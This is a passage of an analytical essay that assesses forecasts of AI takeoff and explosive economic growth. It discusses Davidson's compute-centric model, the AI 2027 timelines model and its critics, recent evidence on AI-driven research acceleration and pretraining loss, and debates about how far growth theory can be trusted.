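Simple extrapolation has also failed. On the figures that Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.3 percent a year around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Someone in 1700 who expected growth to continue at 0.3 percent would have forecast an 80 percent rise in world output over the next two centuries. On Angus Maddison's widely used estimates, output rose more than fivefold. The same method worked extremely well for American income in the century after 1880. Extrapolation works as long as the growth process stays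 the same, but it can't be used to predict when that process will change.

A takeoff would probably be hard to recognise in GDP at first and obvious later. If AI raised growth by one or two points, the increase would look like the one in the 1990s, and forecasters might again need about five years to accept it. Growth of 30 percent would stand out from ordinary fluctuations within a year, but by then the economy would be changing so fast that there would be little time left to prepare.

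Computers are the closest precedent, because everyone could see the technology before it affected growth. In 1987 Solow wrote that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." About eight years later, computers began adding roughly 1.5 points to productivity growth, an effect that faded after about a decade. Official forecasters did not raise their estimates substantially until 2000. However, computers left most tasks to people, while machines in the takeoff models could do nearly all of them.

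## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Economic forecasts take decades to check, but AI changes so fast that we can already check the early part of the forecasts from models published in 2023 and 2025. In that part, people still do much of the research.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson built a semi-endogenous growth model of how AI might come to do all cognitive work. Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI can do 20 percent of that work to when it can do all of it.

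The model assumes that enough training compute could produce such an AI even with the algorithms of 2022. Davidson's best guess, taken from an earlier study, was that this would take 10^36 arithmetic operations, while 10^32 would be enough for the 20 percent level. The model counts better algorithms as extra compute, so the date depends on how fast hardware and software improve and spending grows.

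In Davidson's model, two feedback loops speed up automation. Once AI can do 6 percent of cognitive tasks, investors recognize its value and spend more on training and chips. AI also takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up the automation of further tasks. With Davidson's best guesses as inputs, AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks around 2036 and 100 percent by 2040, a takeoff of a little over three years.

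The main criticism is that these results depend on assumptions few readers would notice. The code calculates the compute needed for every level of automation from just two numbers: the requirement for full automation, and the gap between that and the 20 percent level. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, and leaves the 20 percent level alone. The requirements then change as follows:

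| Share of cognitive tasks | Operations needed, Davidson's best guess | Operations needed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 | 3.2 × 10^30 |
| 5% | 3.7 × 10^30 | 3.2 × 10^29 |

Raising the difficulty of the hardest tasks also makes the easiest ones about 12 times easier, solely because of how the code spaces the difficulty levels. As a result, investors in the model recognise AI's potential two and a half years sooner.

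A second objection is to Davidson's general conclusion that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means AI arrives earlier. This is true in the model, where a user can widen the gap between partial and full automation and hold everything else fixed. In reality, whatever slowed the takeoff might have other effects. A shortage of training data for difficult tasks, for example, could also discourage investors and delay full automation. Davidson had not shown that the inputs are independent, so we learn much less about the world than about the model by changing them one at a time.

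The forecast dates are still ten years away, but one input can be roughly checked now. In the same code, AI automates its first tasks at 10^30 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 to train, according to figures the company disclosed, reported in Chinese by IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. They would reach 10^30 only if algorithms had become 10,000 times as efficient since 2022, a tenfold gain every year. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains, but the threefold rate in Ho and Whitfill's essay would give only an 81-fold gain over the same period. Since AI already does useful research work, 10^36 was probably too high. A lower requirement would bring both dates forward, but it would not show whether the three-year gap between them is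 right.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group supported the scenario with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning roughly an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The authors considered 2027 a plausible year for its arrival, though none of them gave it as their median.

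The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the two methods in AI 2027's timeline model extrapolates METR's time horizons, here the length of task at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, to a chosen threshold. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland set the threshold at ten years and Nikola Jurkovic set it at one and a half months. Each gave about 40 percent probability to exponential growth and another 40 percent to super-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

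That curve is a hyperbola. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so all the doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years, whatever its starting value. From the model's starting value of 15 minutes, it reaches ten years (at 2,000 working hours a year) after 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, delays that date by only eight months. If doublings always took 4.5 months, the same change would delay it by more than 13 years. A Reddit user who tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation found that the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

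Because the forecast barely changes with how good AI is today, it depends almost entirely on the rate at which doubling times shorten. The original version fixed that rate at 10 percent, with no error bars and little explanation. At 5 percent, the 37 months become 51, and at 15 percent they become 28. The starting horizon also had no error bars, though METR's chart showed wide ones.

Lifland and Jurkovic also did not fit the curve to past data. They set its present position and speed and extended it forwards. Extended backwards, it has time horizons doubling about every 12 months in 2019, whereas METR's fit has them doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years the two differ by only about one doubling in ten, so the record does not rule the curve out. But the record does not particularly support it either, and many other accelerating curves pass through the same points.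 METR found a faster doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, based on few models. As titotal points out, this could equally be a lasting move to a faster exponential or a temporary burst.

One argument for the curve was in fact a reason to doubt it. Companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, which makes progress look faster than it was when it is measured by release dates. If two models come out 24 months apart, and the delay shrinks from seven months for the first to one month for the second, the company finished training them 30 months apart, so progress looks 25 percent faster than it was. The authors had taken the shorter delays as a reason to expect acceleration, and they agreed to drop the argument.

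The second method started from the date when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and added time for the skills the benchmark leaves out. The forecasters fitted an S-curve and then adjusted the date by judgment, which the write-up did not make clear.

### The authors' reply and the successor model

Replying for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, Lifland thanked titotal, promised to fix several mistakes and paid a $500 bounty for finding them. He conceded that the choice of super-exponential curve was fairly arbitrary and that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's typical runs. But he maintained the conclusion. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 for the arrival of superhuman coders, with a 25 to 40 percent chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027.

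He mainly defended the model as the least bad one available. Publishing it let readers see where the dates came from and let critics improve on it. He argued that checking every part against data was not feasible because some of the most relevant influences have no data yet, and that leaving them out would also be a modelling choice, possibly a worse one.

This is a good reason to publish a model but a weaker reason to believe it, since the best of several poor forecasts may still be poor, as commenters on the reply objected. Lifland accepted that having so many freely chosen parameters was grounds for distrust. He also said building the model had changed his and Kokotajlo's expectations, so it did more than illustrate what they already believed. A reader can treat the dates as the considered judgment of well-informed people, which the equations helped to make consistent.

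The group released a successor, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It combined the previously separate forecasts of when AI research would be automated and what would happen afterwards. It also made compute for experiments and research taste (skill at choosing what to try) separate inputs. The new model's forecast for full automation of coding was about three years later than the old one's, mostly because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The new model still allowed time horizons to grow super-exponentially.

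Kwa (METR *Notes*, February 2026) reduced this model to eight parameters and projected 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032. The simplification shows which assumptions the date depends on, but it is not independent confirmation, because it starts from the same theory.

Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the *AI 2027* scenario's predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that pace, events that the scenario placed in October 2027 would happen in early 2029.

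Later evidence is mixed on whether the scenario is still running late. Naam found that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than the original scenario implied. But the commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), puts the speed of AI research several months ahead of the scenario. The two are judging different predictions, and with dozens in the scenario, some can come true early and others late.

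### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR staff, who had unusual access to the company, thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and they saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

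Several informed people underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The evidence for acceleration depends on unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue that the trend is unchanged except for a single jump at Claude Mythos.

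The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's progress then held steady at the new rate. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so training for reasoning may explain both, with Anthropic adopting it at scale later.

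If the speedup was a one-off gain from a new training method, progress will stay steady at the higher rate, but if a feedback loop caused it, both companies should speed up again.

### The break in pretraining loss

OpenAI has since published data that look like a second acceleration, though on a different measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

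OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports losses on a fixed sample of the company's own code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the right token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to this record of 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

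Standard scaling laws suggested a slowdown. They have the form

loss = E + k C^(−α)

where C is training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, and E is a floor that no model can get below. If C grows at a steady rate, each year removes the same percentage of the distance to the floor, so the yearly falls shrink. With 0.5 to go and 10 percent of it removed each year, loss falls by 0.050, then 0.045, then 0.041. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the growth rate of C must have risen more than sevenfold, unless the law itself changed.

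None of the growth models in the earlier sections forecast pretraining loss, so none of them had a clear success. Those with a feedback loop predicted faster progress once AI helped with research, and in that general sense the break supports them over a steady trend.

The timing fits a feedback loop less well. With Chan and colleagues' numbers for fully automated research, growth speeds up gradually and becomes seven times as fast only after about 14 months, when software is nearly 150 times better. OpenAI has not fully automated its research, yet the break appears around a single month. The break looks abrupt partly because the method fits two lines, which must meet at a corner. Data from 13 models are too few to distinguish a sharp corner from a gradual bend.

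OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It also says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. If that is right, the acceleration comes mainly from decisions people made years earlier, and the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research has only begun to contribute.

The slow years before 2026 also make the break look larger. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. The factor of seven therefore compares a renewed effort in pretraining with a period when most gains came from elsewhere.

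Measurement problems could account for some of the pattern. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress. The change came in 2024, too early to explain the fall in 2026. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 on the same sample, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, which suggests that low scores are not specific to OpenAI's training data.

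A fall in loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

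| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points below it. A sevenfold acceleration in one stage of training could therefore produce a much smaller acceleration in capability.

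Growing compute makes it harder to estimate the strength of the feedback loop from such data, because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. In a hypothetical example of Davidson's, a company's new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient as last year's when it uses them to train a larger model, but only 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale. Using the second figure, which is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion, would lower an estimate of r by about a quarter. Only the companies have the data to calculate the real correction, but Davidson expects it to be small because they probably measure their progress every few months and compute grows little in between.

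OpenAI nevertheless expects more than a continuation of the trend. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI, which has produced an avalanche of advances in mathematics, could conceivably do the same for pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about half a year at the new rate and about three years at the old one. But according to the same article, nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so even a correct forecast of the loss would leave the consequences uncertain.

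### Looking for a singularity in economic statistics

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus proposed ways to detect an approaching takeoff from economic data. His argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between information technology and other inputs. As computing gets cheaper, firms spend a shrinking share of their income on it if the elasticity is below 1, and a growing share if the elasticity is above 1. As that growing share approaches 100 percent, the whole economy starts to grow as fast as computing does.

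An economy on the first path should show signs of it long before growth explodes. Productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be growing faster than output and earning a rising share of income, and computers and software should be a growing share of the capital stock. Nordhaus checked these and similar signs, mostly in American data. Most were absent, and productivity growth had been slowing. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that any singularity would be on the order of a century away. For example, a share that starts at 40 percent and gains half a point a year takes 120 years to reach 100 percent.

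In the nearest thing to a later update, Jones and Tonetti also get a negative result, finding that computers' share of US business income has fallen since about 2000. Both datasets mostly describe machines that could not do the work of a programmer or a researcher. Once machines can do that work, the elasticity could rise, and the warning signs might then appear over a few years instead of decades. The tests are therefore much more useful for ruling out a takeoff that computers had already begun than one that AI might begin later.

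AI capability has so far grown much faster than economic output. Lee reports that METR's time horizons rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a 1,440-fold increase. Over roughly the same period, US output per hour grew by about 2 to 3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. If AI had added a full percentage point to annual growth for three years, output would be about 3 percent higher than otherwise. World output was still growing at around 3 percent a year, and by late 2026 no large economy had come near the 20 or 30 percent growth in the more extreme forecasts.

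Part of the gap arises because AI work that passes a benchmark is often not good enough for the workplace. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests of a leading coding benchmark. The bottleneck models imply the rest of the gap, because software is a small part of the economy.

Slow GDP growth so far does not refute the takeoff models, because most of them predict the economic effects only after AI has automated research or a large share of all work. It is evidence against treating a longer time horizon as a proportional gain in output. Slow growth is a bigger problem for GATE, whose default settings put explosive growth as early as 2027.

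### What an early record can test

By December 2026, 20 months after *AI 2027* appeared, the two curves in its timelines model had hardly separated:

| Months from the start | Horizon if doublings always take 4.5 months | Horizon if each doubling takes 10% less time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.3 times | 7.7 times | 1.2 |
| 20 | 22 times | 48 times | 2.2 |
| 24 | 40 times | 150 times | 3.7 |
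| 36 | 256 times | about 40,000 times | 155 |

METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of more than six. The two curves differ by a factor of 2.2, which is too small to detect with an interval that wide, so accurate predictions up to now would not show which curve is right. By April 2028 even very poor measurements could distinguish the curves, but the faster one would reach the threshold of ten years about a month later.

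Early errors in a forecast mostly show that its dates need correcting. If the measurable quantities in *AI 2027* advanced at 65 percent of the forecast pace, the scenario was too fast, but the same story could still unfold a year or two later. The revisions have also been large. Between April and December 2025, the *AI 2027* group pushed back its date for automated coding by about three years, longer than the time originally left until the end of 2027. Less than a year later, METR's findings at Anthropic led many people to bring their own dates forward again.

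The forecasts' most extreme claims are about progress after AI has taken over the research. These claims depend on the value of r when hardware is fixed, the shortest possible training time and how much work still needs people. None of these can be isolated from the record while human researchers and fast-growing computing power both contribute to progress. A model could therefore be right about every date up to full automation and still be wrong about whether progress then explodes or fades.

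## How much weight the models deserve

The case against relying on takeoff models has four steps: a theory deserves trust where people have tested it; economists have tested growth theory only weakly, even on ordinary economies; an AI takeoff would lie far outside the conditions they have tested; and the models' forecasts therefore deserve little weight. Each step is plausible, but each has a serious reply. The replies don't make the forecast dates more reliable, but they limit what a sceptic can conclude, because anyone who discards the models still has to expect some rate of growth.

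### Testing ideas on familiar ground

*Test Near, Apply Far* (Hanson, 2008) argues that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them where data are plentiful before applying them to the unknown. Robin Hanson, the economist who described history as a series of growth modes, wrote it during a blog debate about AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Companies often asked Hanson whether prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could forecast the distant future. He said yes, but told them to settle any doubts on short-range questions, where many similar forecasts soon come due. Likewise, a physicist who explains the voids between galaxies by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby.

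Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have handled the arrival of human intelligence, using only ideas that an observer could have tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some such observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. His rule can therefore leave a forecaster without a usable theory just when something new is about to happen. A theory's failure to pass nearby tests is thus weak evidence that nothing unusual is coming, though this doesn't make untested theories reliable.

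Yudkowsky also objected that passing a test can mean little, because several theories often fit the same data. His example was recombinant growth, a theory that the economist Martin Weitzman developed in the 1990s, in which new ideas come from combining old ones. If inventors combine ideas three at a time, N existing ideas allow

N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6

combinations. A hundred ideas give 161,700, far more than anyone could explore, so growth depends on how many people are searching. But any theory with more ideas than searchers makes the same prediction. The formula fits the record without the record having tested it.

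The untested part could start to matter after automation, so two theories that give the same account of all of history can give different forecasts of an AI takeoff. Suppose inventors combined ideas in pairs instead of triples, so that a hundred ideas gave only 4,950 combinations. A society that tries ten a year would not notice the difference for centuries. Automated researchers who tried 10,000 a year would run out of pairs in six months but would need 16 years to get through the triples, even if none of the combinations added new ideas to the stock.

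Yudkowsky made the same point about Moore's law. Computing speed has historically doubled about every 18 months. That could mean 18 months of calendar time or 18 months of researchers' thinking time, and no measurement can distinguish the two while human brains run at a constant speed. Suppose the researchers are themselves software and move to faster chips after each doubling. If calendar time is what matters, each doubling still takes 18 months, but if thinking time matters, the next doublings take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky called this scenario wholly unrealistic, but thought that what we know about causes favours the thinking-time reading, because engineers' thinking, rather than the passage of calendar time, drives chip design.

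In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky's general advice was to look beyond the data and reason from the causes of a trend when those causes are about to change. But he claimed only rough conclusions for this method, not the precise figures that takeoff models produce. It might show that progress should speed up at some point, but not that the doubling time should halve.

Hanson answered that testing is a matter of degree, and that confidence should vary with it. He preferred to make small changes to standard economic models, and had built a model this way in which machines gradually take over human work. Yudkowsky complained that the model left out minds that think faster than people, and asked who decides how many new assumptions make a model untested. Hanson offered no precise cutoff. Still, caution about theories need not lead to a cautious forecast. Davidson reports, for example, that if computers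 become twice as productive every two years, full automation in Hanson's model raises growth from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent.

The two later moved somewhat closer on method. In a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky wrote that the central question was the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability an AI gains when it uses its existing ability to improve AI. He proposed that each side write down its curve for these returns and state which historical observations would refute it. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson wrote that his main criticism of AI risk discussions was their use of poorly tested ideas. He suggested comparing an idea with many examples and checking whether related ideas give the same answer about the same case.

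The estimates of r for computer vision, chess and language models are checks of this kind on the idea production function, and they fall on both sides of the threshold of 1. By Hanson's standard, the equation is usable, but nobody should be confident about whether the true r is above or below 1.

### How much growth theory has to get right

The second step of the sceptical argument is that growth theory is poorly tested even in ordinary economies. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, accept that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get, but think the semi-endogenous theory does relatively well. They say it explains three facts: growth accelerated while technology limited population, it stopped accelerating in the twentieth century as population growth slowed, and the fastest sustained growth has been of the same order as the fastest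 population growth, around 3 percent a year.

These successes are modest. Economists knew all three facts, at least roughly, when they built the models, and the third matches only in order of magnitude. A better test is under way, because population growth is slowing in most of the world. On Bloom and colleagues' estimate of r, research effort that grows by 5 percent a year supports productivity growth of 1.6 percent, while 1 percent growth in effort supports only 0.3 percent. If growth in research effort slows for decades and productivity growth doesn't, that would be strong evidence against the theory. AI could spoil this test by doing much of the research.

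The better reply to the second step is that explosive growth doesn't depend on a theory of ideas at all. Erdil and Besiroglu show this with a model in which technology never improves. Output can pay for machines and for AI workers, and doubling both doubles output. The economy then grows by more than 30 percent a year if an AI that does one person's work costs no more than

s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000 per AI worker. At 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached, it is about $40,000.

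To estimate the actual cost, they assume that an AI worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, for which a common best guess is 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, this cost about $15,000, just within the limit. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. If it is ten times higher, the AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to save its entire output. Hardware prices were halving every two and a half years, which would make up for a tenfold error in a little over eight years. The $15,000 estimate also leaves out robots, and industrial ones cost on the order of $100,000 each.

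This argument relies on an uncertain cost instead of an uncertain theory, which is an improvement because people can look up the cost of running an AI system. It still assumes that doubling workers and machines can double output. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that many kinds of standard models predict explosive growth once AI can replace workers, and they count this agreement as evidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the models share most of their assumptions about how inputs produce output. If those assumptions fail in an automated economy, the models will all fail.

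### Thorstad on the burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a stronger version of the second step in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this would require very fast growth in intelligence over a long period, and that the claim's defenders have given little reason to expect it. He doubts such growth because ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks hold back the whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. In fields like chess and weather forecasting, roughly steady gains have also required exponentially more computing power. Since the claim is extraordinary, Thorstad thinks its supporters need strong evidence to overcome these doubts.

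The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that an AI slightly better than people at designing AI could build a successor better by at least a similar proportion, which could do the same in turn. How far this process goes depends heavily on whether the gains shrink. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as good as the original. But if each gain is 5 percent smaller than the one before (10 percent, then 9.5, then about 9), the total improvement never exceeds about sevenfold. Nobody could reliably distinguish the two series by looking at the first few generations, so a plausible claim about the first steps is no evidence for the hundredfold result.

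Thorstad's evidence about computing power is less decisive, because steady gains on one scale, such as chess ratings, can be exponential on another. The growth assumptions are also better supported than they were in the philosophical works he criticises, now that Ho and Whitfill have estimated the returns to AI research. But their data are sparse, so Thorstad is still right to ask for better evidence. He shows that supporters have not proved their case, but forecasters have to estimate how likely a claim is, and an unproved claim can still be fairly likely.

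### Davidson's three stories

The third step is that takeoff lies outside the range of past experience. Davidson considers whether his report amounts to saying that "this time is different", and answers both yes and no. He assumes that AI research will eventually pay off far more than the average research of the past century. But he also sees the period since 1880 as the unusual one, because before then extra output produced extra workers, and AI would restore that pattern.

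This reply works for the direction of change but much less well for its size, because we cannot tell from the ancient record how fast the loop would run with machines instead of people. The Lucas critique also applies, because firms and governments would behave differently in an automated economy.

Davidson groups the possibilities into three stories. The standard story is based on the past 150 years, when income per person in the leading countries grew by about 2 percent a year, and projects something similar up to 2100. He defines it broadly enough to include a marked slowdown or a rise to 4 percent. The explosive growth story is based on the past 10,000 years, over which growth accelerated, and projects that the acceleration will resume, with growth reaching 30 percent by 2100. According to the ignorance story, we don't understand the long acceleration or the recent steadiness well enough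 to rely on either. Growth has risen a great deal before, so it might again, but nobody should confidently expect it to.

Someone who accepts the ignorance story claims not to understand growth, and so has no basis for rejecting every model in which sufficiently advanced AI causes explosive growth. They can rule out explosive growth only if they are sure that AI will not advance that far. The same applies to people who think that growth rose in a single step around the Industrial Revolution. They would need a reason to think there will be no further steps, and being unable to imagine another step is not enough.

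Davidson also built a model that relies on very little theory. It divides history into periods in which world output grew by 60 percent, and records how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. It then projects future growth by drawing at random from those changes, with more weight on recent ones. The growth rate has risen by about 40 percent, on average, each time output has doubled. If that continued from today's 3.5 percent, the rate would pass 30 percent after seven doublings, or roughly 65 years.

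With Davidson's preferred settings, the median date for explosive growth is 2093, about half a century later than in Roodman's model. These settings imply a 10 percent chance that it comes by 2036 and a 15 percent chance that it never comes. The date is later mainly because each of Davidson's projections starts from actual growth instead of the faster growth that Roodman's equation implies. Both models use the same history, so the 50-year gap is a fair measure of how little that history determines the date.

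### How Davidson reached his probabilities

Davidson finds the ignorance story reasonable but puts more weight on a specific account, in which a feedback loop between people and ideas drove growth until birth rates fell. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), the blog post that introduced his findings, he puts the probability of explosive growth this century at 10 percent or more. He multiplies a chance of more than 30 percent that human-level AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth.

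The 10 percent is a lower bound. In an appendix to the full report, Davidson gives a central estimate of about 30 percent, built from these parts:

| Judgment | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2080, AI can do any job that a person can do remotely | 45% |
| Such AI tends to cause explosive growth | 80% |
| No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
| All three | 27% |
| Explosive growth happens without such AI | 1% |

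Davidson's 45 percent is a weighted average of three earlier forecasts. He gives 70 percent of the weight to a study by his colleague Ajeya Cotra of when enough computing power will be affordable, and splits the rest equally between a survey of AI researchers and an earlier report of his own. His 75 percent is close to a guess, since he had done very little research on bottlenecks of this kind.

The 80 percent figure accounts for doubts about growth theory. Davidson started with 80 percent confidence in theories that attribute growth to ideas. He raised this to 90 percent because some other theories also predict explosive growth from full automation, then cut it back to 80 percent in case no existing theory can be trusted once machines replace people. The sceptical argument of this section therefore lowers the probability at one step of the forecast by 10 percentage points.

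A stronger sceptic could cut the 80 percent to 40 and leave everything else alone, which gives a total of about 15 percent. Cutting it to 20 gives about 8 percent. Even these figures assume that explosive growth is impossible whenever the theories fail, which a sceptic cannot know. Distrust of growth theory can thus reduce the probability to a half or a quarter of Davidson's figure, but a sceptic would have to be nearly certain that the theories are wrong to treat the possibility as negligible.

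Davidson writes that on another day his estimate might have been as low as 15 percent or as high as 60. Much of the evidence since 2021 concerns the first row of the table, because AI can now complete software tasks that take a person a week. Raising that row from 45 to 90 percent would double the total to more than 50 percent. The other rows have barely been tested, since no economy has yet automated most of its work.

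Davidson's blog post also gives a probability of at least 25 percent that by 2100 the world economy will double only about every 50 years, or grow 1.4 percent a year. The full report's central estimate for a comparable slowdown is about 40 percent. Both estimates combine the semi-endogenous theory with forecasts of slower population growth. Davidson puts about 75 percent weight on this theory as an explanation of modern growth. For a world without highly capable AI, he lowers this to a 65 percent chance of a slowdown, because weaker AI might still speed growth up a little.

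### The odds that other forecasters give

Erdil and Besiroglu give somewhat higher odds. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI automates nearly all work. In their introduction, they put the odds of both happening at about even, which would imply that they are almost sure of the automation. They say in a footnote that they find this plausible but don't argue for it in the paper, so their evidence supports only the conditional estimate.

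They reach it by examining possible obstacles separately. They think regulation, slow automation, unreliable AI and errors in economic statistics are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They think it very unlikely that the increasing difficulty of research, a preference for being served by humans or physical limits will prevent it, or that AI's effects will be as ordinary as those of computers and electricity.

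Many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 15 percent and "very unlikely" means 5 percent. If these eight obstacles were independent, the chance that at least one of them prevented explosive growth would be 57 percent. If they overlapped completely, it would be only 15 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect considerable overlap. For example, if very capable AI can get around one bottleneck well, it can probably get around others well too.

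Overlap alone would therefore justify a probability well above 50 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu don't go that high, partly because the prediction applies economic models to conditions in which no one has seen them work. They warn against high confidence in explosive growth for the same reason, but also against high confidence that it won't happen. If AI can do most or all tasks, they consider any probability of explosive growth below 20 percent unreasonably low.

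The economist Matt Clancy's estimate falls just below that line. In Asterisk's debate, he gives explosive growth a 10 to 20 percent chance once the whole economy uses AI, and expects it to be at the low end of explosive if it happens. His opponent, Besiroglu, gives it 65 percent. Both know the main models and objections, so much of the gap must come from their starting beliefs about how surprising such growth would be and how far to trust a model that predicts it.

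New evidence may not quickly close the gap between people who disagree about explosive growth. Suppose one person gives it a 15 percent chance and another gives it 65 percent, and both see a result that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to about 35 percent and the second to about 85 percent. They would still be about 50 points apart, even though both had responded correctly.

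Erdil and Besiroglu discuss an argument based on earlier inventions. Electricity, cars and computers changed daily life without pushing growth in the leading countries above its usual 2 percent, so we should start by giving any new technology a low probability of doing so. They accept this argument for technologies in general, and wouldn't expect explosive growth from fusion power. But they argue that AI is different because labour is the one major input that people cannot increase by investing more. That is a good reason to treat AI as a special case, but it comes from growth theory, so people who distrust the theory will find it less persuasive.

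### Why distrust does not lead to 2 percent

A forecast of 2 percent annual growth also rests on assumptions, though it can look like what remains when one discards the models. Davidson explains that many statistical projections assume growth fluctuates around a fixed average. Such a model would estimate a constant average even if it were fitted to data in which growth was clearly accelerating. In the two projections he examined, growth of 30 percent is more than 25 standard deviations above the mean. Odds that extreme come from the assumption of a fixed average, because a century of data could not support them.

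Growth theory offers little support for the 2 percent forecast, partly because of the knife-edge problem. Davidson found fewer theoretical reasons to expect steady growth than he had anticipated, and concluded that the twentieth century might have been a transition from accelerating to slowing growth. Anyone who rejects growth theory therefore gives up a reason to worry about stagnation as well as takeoff.

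The two kinds of forecast are still not equally doubtful, because extrapolating steady growth worked for American income over most of the twentieth century and no takeoff model has a similar success. Hanson's rule therefore favours extrapolation while people do most of the work. Once machines do most of the work, it favours neither forecast, because nobody has tested a 2 percent trend in an automated economy either.

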